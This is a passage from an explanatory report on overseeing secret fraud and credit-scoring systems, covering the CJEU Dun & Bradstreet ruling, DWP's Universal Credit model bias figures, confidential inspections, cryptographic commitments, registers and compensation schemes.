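Compliance has been slow. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was still urging countries to amend theirs.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The third case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. An Austrian court ruled that the credit agency owed her a better explanation. When she sought to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused to enforce it on the grounds that the agency had told her enough.

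In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data mattered and how. A complicated formula wouldn't meet that standard. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a company's trade secrets were at stake, because a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case. The case then went back to the Vienna court to decide what she should get.

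The suggested explanation would be awkward for a fraud system. Honest customers and thieves would both want to be told, "We would have accepted the payment if it had been under €200." The balancing by a regulator or court therefore matters more for fraud than for credit, where few borrowers try to defeat the system.

The ruling applies only to automated decisions. A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA makes it harder for an operator to avoid the ruling by adding a human reviewer, because it held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. Police work falls under a separate data protection law.

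### What Parliament learned about Britain's benefits department

The courts in these cases could order disclosure, but Parliament and the public usually have to ask the right question to get information, as recent statements by DWP show.

In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had sent for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how referrals and results differed by protected characteristics such as age, sex and race. According to UK Parliament's record, the minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures. In November, the department's permanent secretary told MPs about a live test, also covered by IBTimes UK, of a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for review.

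Both statements can be accurate. The advances model sends a payment request to an employee, who approves or declines it, and the department doesn't call that a fraud investigation. The model in the live test helps choose which existing claims to check for correctness. If the check finds signs of fraud, an employee may refer the claim to investigators, so the model hasn't referred it "directly". The test may also have started after the October answer.

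The answer was still unhelpful. When a model's flag delays a payment, the claimant is unlikely to care which team received the flag. The department had already published some referral and outcome rates for the advances model, and the minister could have pointed Spencer to them. MPs would learn more by asking about every model that influences which claims staff check, whatever the department calls the check.

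### How the figures came out

The rates were published only after years of pressure. In an undated answer on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government said its bias screening had found no areas of concern and promised to publish the results in summer 2024. But Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 had found statistically significant differences for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality. The Public Law Project obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request.

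Parliamentary pressure also led the department to commit to publishing its bias analysis. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the commitment came after the Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

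The fairness assessment that DWP published in July 2025 compares groups by how likely the model was to refer their requests and how likely staff were to refuse those requests once referred.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
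| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The results for older claimants are the most worrying, because the model referred them more often and a larger share of those referrals were wrong. If half of the referrals in the comparison group were correct, people aged 55 to 65 were about four times as likely as that group to be referred by mistake. The department acknowledged that the model worked less well than expected for some groups and promised to retrain it.

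A similar refusal rate for non-UK nationals could mean the model had correctly found more fraud among their requests. Even so, honest non-UK nationals would have been at least about twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check. Under Cofone and Strandburg's approach, that difference wouldn't prove discrimination, but the department would have to explain it.

DWP measured only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. DWP said nationality isn't a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. Trendall reported that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

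One of the published figures is also hard to interpret. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a comparison sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of that sample were high-risk requests, the model could be at most about twice as effective. The department may have meant that it sampled both kinds of request at the same rate, or it may have adjusted the result. An inspector with access to the data could quickly find out.

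### A confidential inspection

One watchdog did get access when it investigated whether the advances model discriminated by nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that IMA officials visited the department, saw classified information, and concluded that "nationality, or similar" wasn't a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage from it. The IMA closed the case in August.

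The visit shows that an operator can let outsiders see a fraud model without publishing it, but also that the public may learn little from an inspection. The IMA's summary gives no error rates and doesn't explain how its conclusion fits with the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals. Removing nationality from a model doesn't stop other features from acting as proxies for it, as the Dutch student finance agency discovered with its rule about where students lived. The referral rate covers all non-UK nationals, so the rate for EU citizens may have been lower, but the IMA could have published that rate without helping fraudsters.

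MPs may be better informed. In July, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gave the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in September.

### Comparing the instruments

Each of the main ways to oversee a partly secret system deals with a different problem.

| Instrument | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
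|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | High error rates, biased data, weak human review | Changes after the audit | Fees and staff time |
| Inspection by a regulator | Missing records, misleading claims by the operator | Problems that inspectors lack the time or skill to find | Permanent technical staff |
| Cryptographic commitment | A rule that someone secretly changes or applies unevenly | A bad rule that applies to everyone | Computing and specialist design |
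| Non-public register | Systems that supervisors didn't know about | Poor performance | Paperwork |
| Expiry date on an exemption | Exemptions that nobody can still justify | Harm before the date | Repeated reviews |
| Payment during appeal | Hardship while a wrong decision stands | People who don't appeal | Money paid to ineligible people |
| Compensation | Part of the victim's loss, careless thresholds | People who never learn of the mistake | Payments and administration |

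### Auditors and inspectors

The best evidence for audits comes from public auditors with legal powers to see a system. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed its basic requirements. Problems included poor control over performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. The court published these findings without publishing the algorithms. In Britain, the National Audit Office revealed that the tax authority had postponed its payroll check on Child Benefit claims, but only after thousands of families had lost money.

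Auditors hired by the operator are less reassuring. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's welfare model before the disappointing pilot. It may have done its work properly, since a design review can't show how a system will perform in practice. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Cofone and Strandburg therefore advise paying attention to who funds an audit. A regulator could choose the auditor and require the operator to pay.

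A permanent regulator can re-examine a system after it changes, which makes it better suited to models that operators retrain often. The regulator needs staff who understand both the software and the work it supports, because a machine learning expert may not know what a normal benefits claim looks like, and a former fraud investigator may not know how to test a model. Many regulators, like Europe's underfunded data protection authorities, may struggle to afford either kind of expert.

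Confidential inspection also depends on the operator's honesty. In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that the security service MI5 had unlawfully held intercepted data for years before it told its inspector about the problem in 2019. The inspector had visited regularly, but MI5 knew its own computer systems far better than the inspector did. Inspectors should therefore choose their own files and run their own tests instead of relying on the operator's presentation.

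Inspectors can also become too close to the people they inspect. They may share the agency's view of the threat, hope to work there later or fear losing access. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't tell when an inspection is weak. Cofone and Strandburg admit that every intermediary introduces new conflicts of interest and that no perfect solution exists. They think expert government agencies are best suited to inspecting private companies, since a government inspecting itself has an obvious conflict. Inspectors could at least publish the questions they asked, the number of cases they examined and the error rates they found.

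### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using cryptography to check a secret rule. Before it assesses anyone, the agency publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It combines the rule $m$ with a long random number $r$ and publishes the result of a one-way function:

$$c = H(m, r)$$

Nobody can work back from the published value $c$ to the rule, and the agency can't later substitute a different rule that gives the same $c$. Without the random number, a fraudster could try every plausible threshold until one produced $c$.

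The agency commits to each claimant's data in a similar way. After the decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm, without seeing the rule, that the committed rule produces this result from the committed data. If an official had secretly lowered the threshold for an enemy or raised it for a friend, the agency couldn't produce a valid proof.

The method can't show that the rule is fair or the data correct. If the British tax authority had used it to match travel records, the proofs would have confirmed that the authority consistently treated families that came home by ferry as suspected emigrants. The method also can't prove that a human reviewer thought carefully. Producing a proof takes much more computing than making the decision, although this matters less for a simple scoring rule than for a large model.

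Kroll and colleagues proposed a design but did not test it in the field, so there is little evidence on how it would work in a fraud department. A related technique has worked for website security certificates. Issuers record each certificate in public logs that they can't secretly alter, and in 2015 Google used such a log to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Even a basic cryptographic commitment could help an inspector confirm that the model they are shown is the one the agency uses.

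### Registers and expiry dates

People can't inspect a system they don't know about, so a register is useful even though it can't show whether a system works. Making registration compulsory seems to matter. According to Trendall, Britain's public register had 125 entries by April 2026, and departments had published all but nine of them since the start of 2025, after the government told them to. The instruction is still only guidance, so the register may be incomplete.

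The EU's closed register for police systems will give supervisors a similar list, but no one else will be able to spot omissions or unexplained changes. US Homeland Security removed safeguard descriptions from its inventory, and journalists noticed only because both versions were public. A compromise would be to publish the number of systems in the closed register, their general purposes and the dates of their last inspections.

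An expiry date shifts the burden to an exemption's supporters, who must persuade lawmakers to renew it. American surveillance law offers some evidence, although it doesn't concern AI. The National Security Agency's programme for collecting phone records cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to only one significant investigation, according to a federal oversight board. The agency had already suspended the programme when its legal authority expired in March 2020. But Congress renewed another surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024 despite repeated reports of misuse. A deadline works best if the law also requires the operator to publish evidence beforehand, such as error rates with and without the secrecy it wants to keep.

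### Protecting people while mistakes are corrected

The last two instruments don't require anyone to see inside the system. Suppose an agency decides to stop payments of £150 a month to 1,000 families, 600 of whom are eligible, and appeals take two months. If everyone appeals and the agency keeps paying until the appeals are decided, it pays ineligible families £120,000 and can recover some of it. It also pays eligible families £180,000 that they are owed and would otherwise have to go without during their appeals.

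The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of trade-off in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments. In 1976 it declined to extend the rule to disability benefits, partly because those recipients don't have to be poor to qualify. The protection works less well for new claims, such as a Universal Credit advance, because there is no existing payment to continue. It is also riskier when a criminal has used a false identity and will disappear with the money. A small emergency payment after an identity check would reduce both problems.

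Compensation can change an operator's behaviour as well as help its victims. In the earlier example, a missed fraud cost £500, but the agency bore only £50 of the cost of a wrongful accusation, so it gained by flagging any claim with at least a 9% chance of being fraudulent. If it also had to pay each wrongly accused person £450, that threshold would rise to 50%.

Public agencies pay compensation with taxpayers' money, so the incentive may be weaker unless the payments come from the responsible team's budget. An agency that pays for every admitted mistake also has a reason to admit fewer. Compensation may also reach few people, as it did after Britain's Child Benefit suspensions. Automatic payments after a successful appeal would reach more people, but even a generous scheme can take years when officials have to assess each person's losses, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

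Compensating only the victims of missed fraud can increase false positives. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 a claim. This protects victims and gives banks a good reason to improve detection. But it raises the cost of missing a fraud without raising the cost of blocking an honest payment, so a bank acting in its financial interest will flag more innocent customers.
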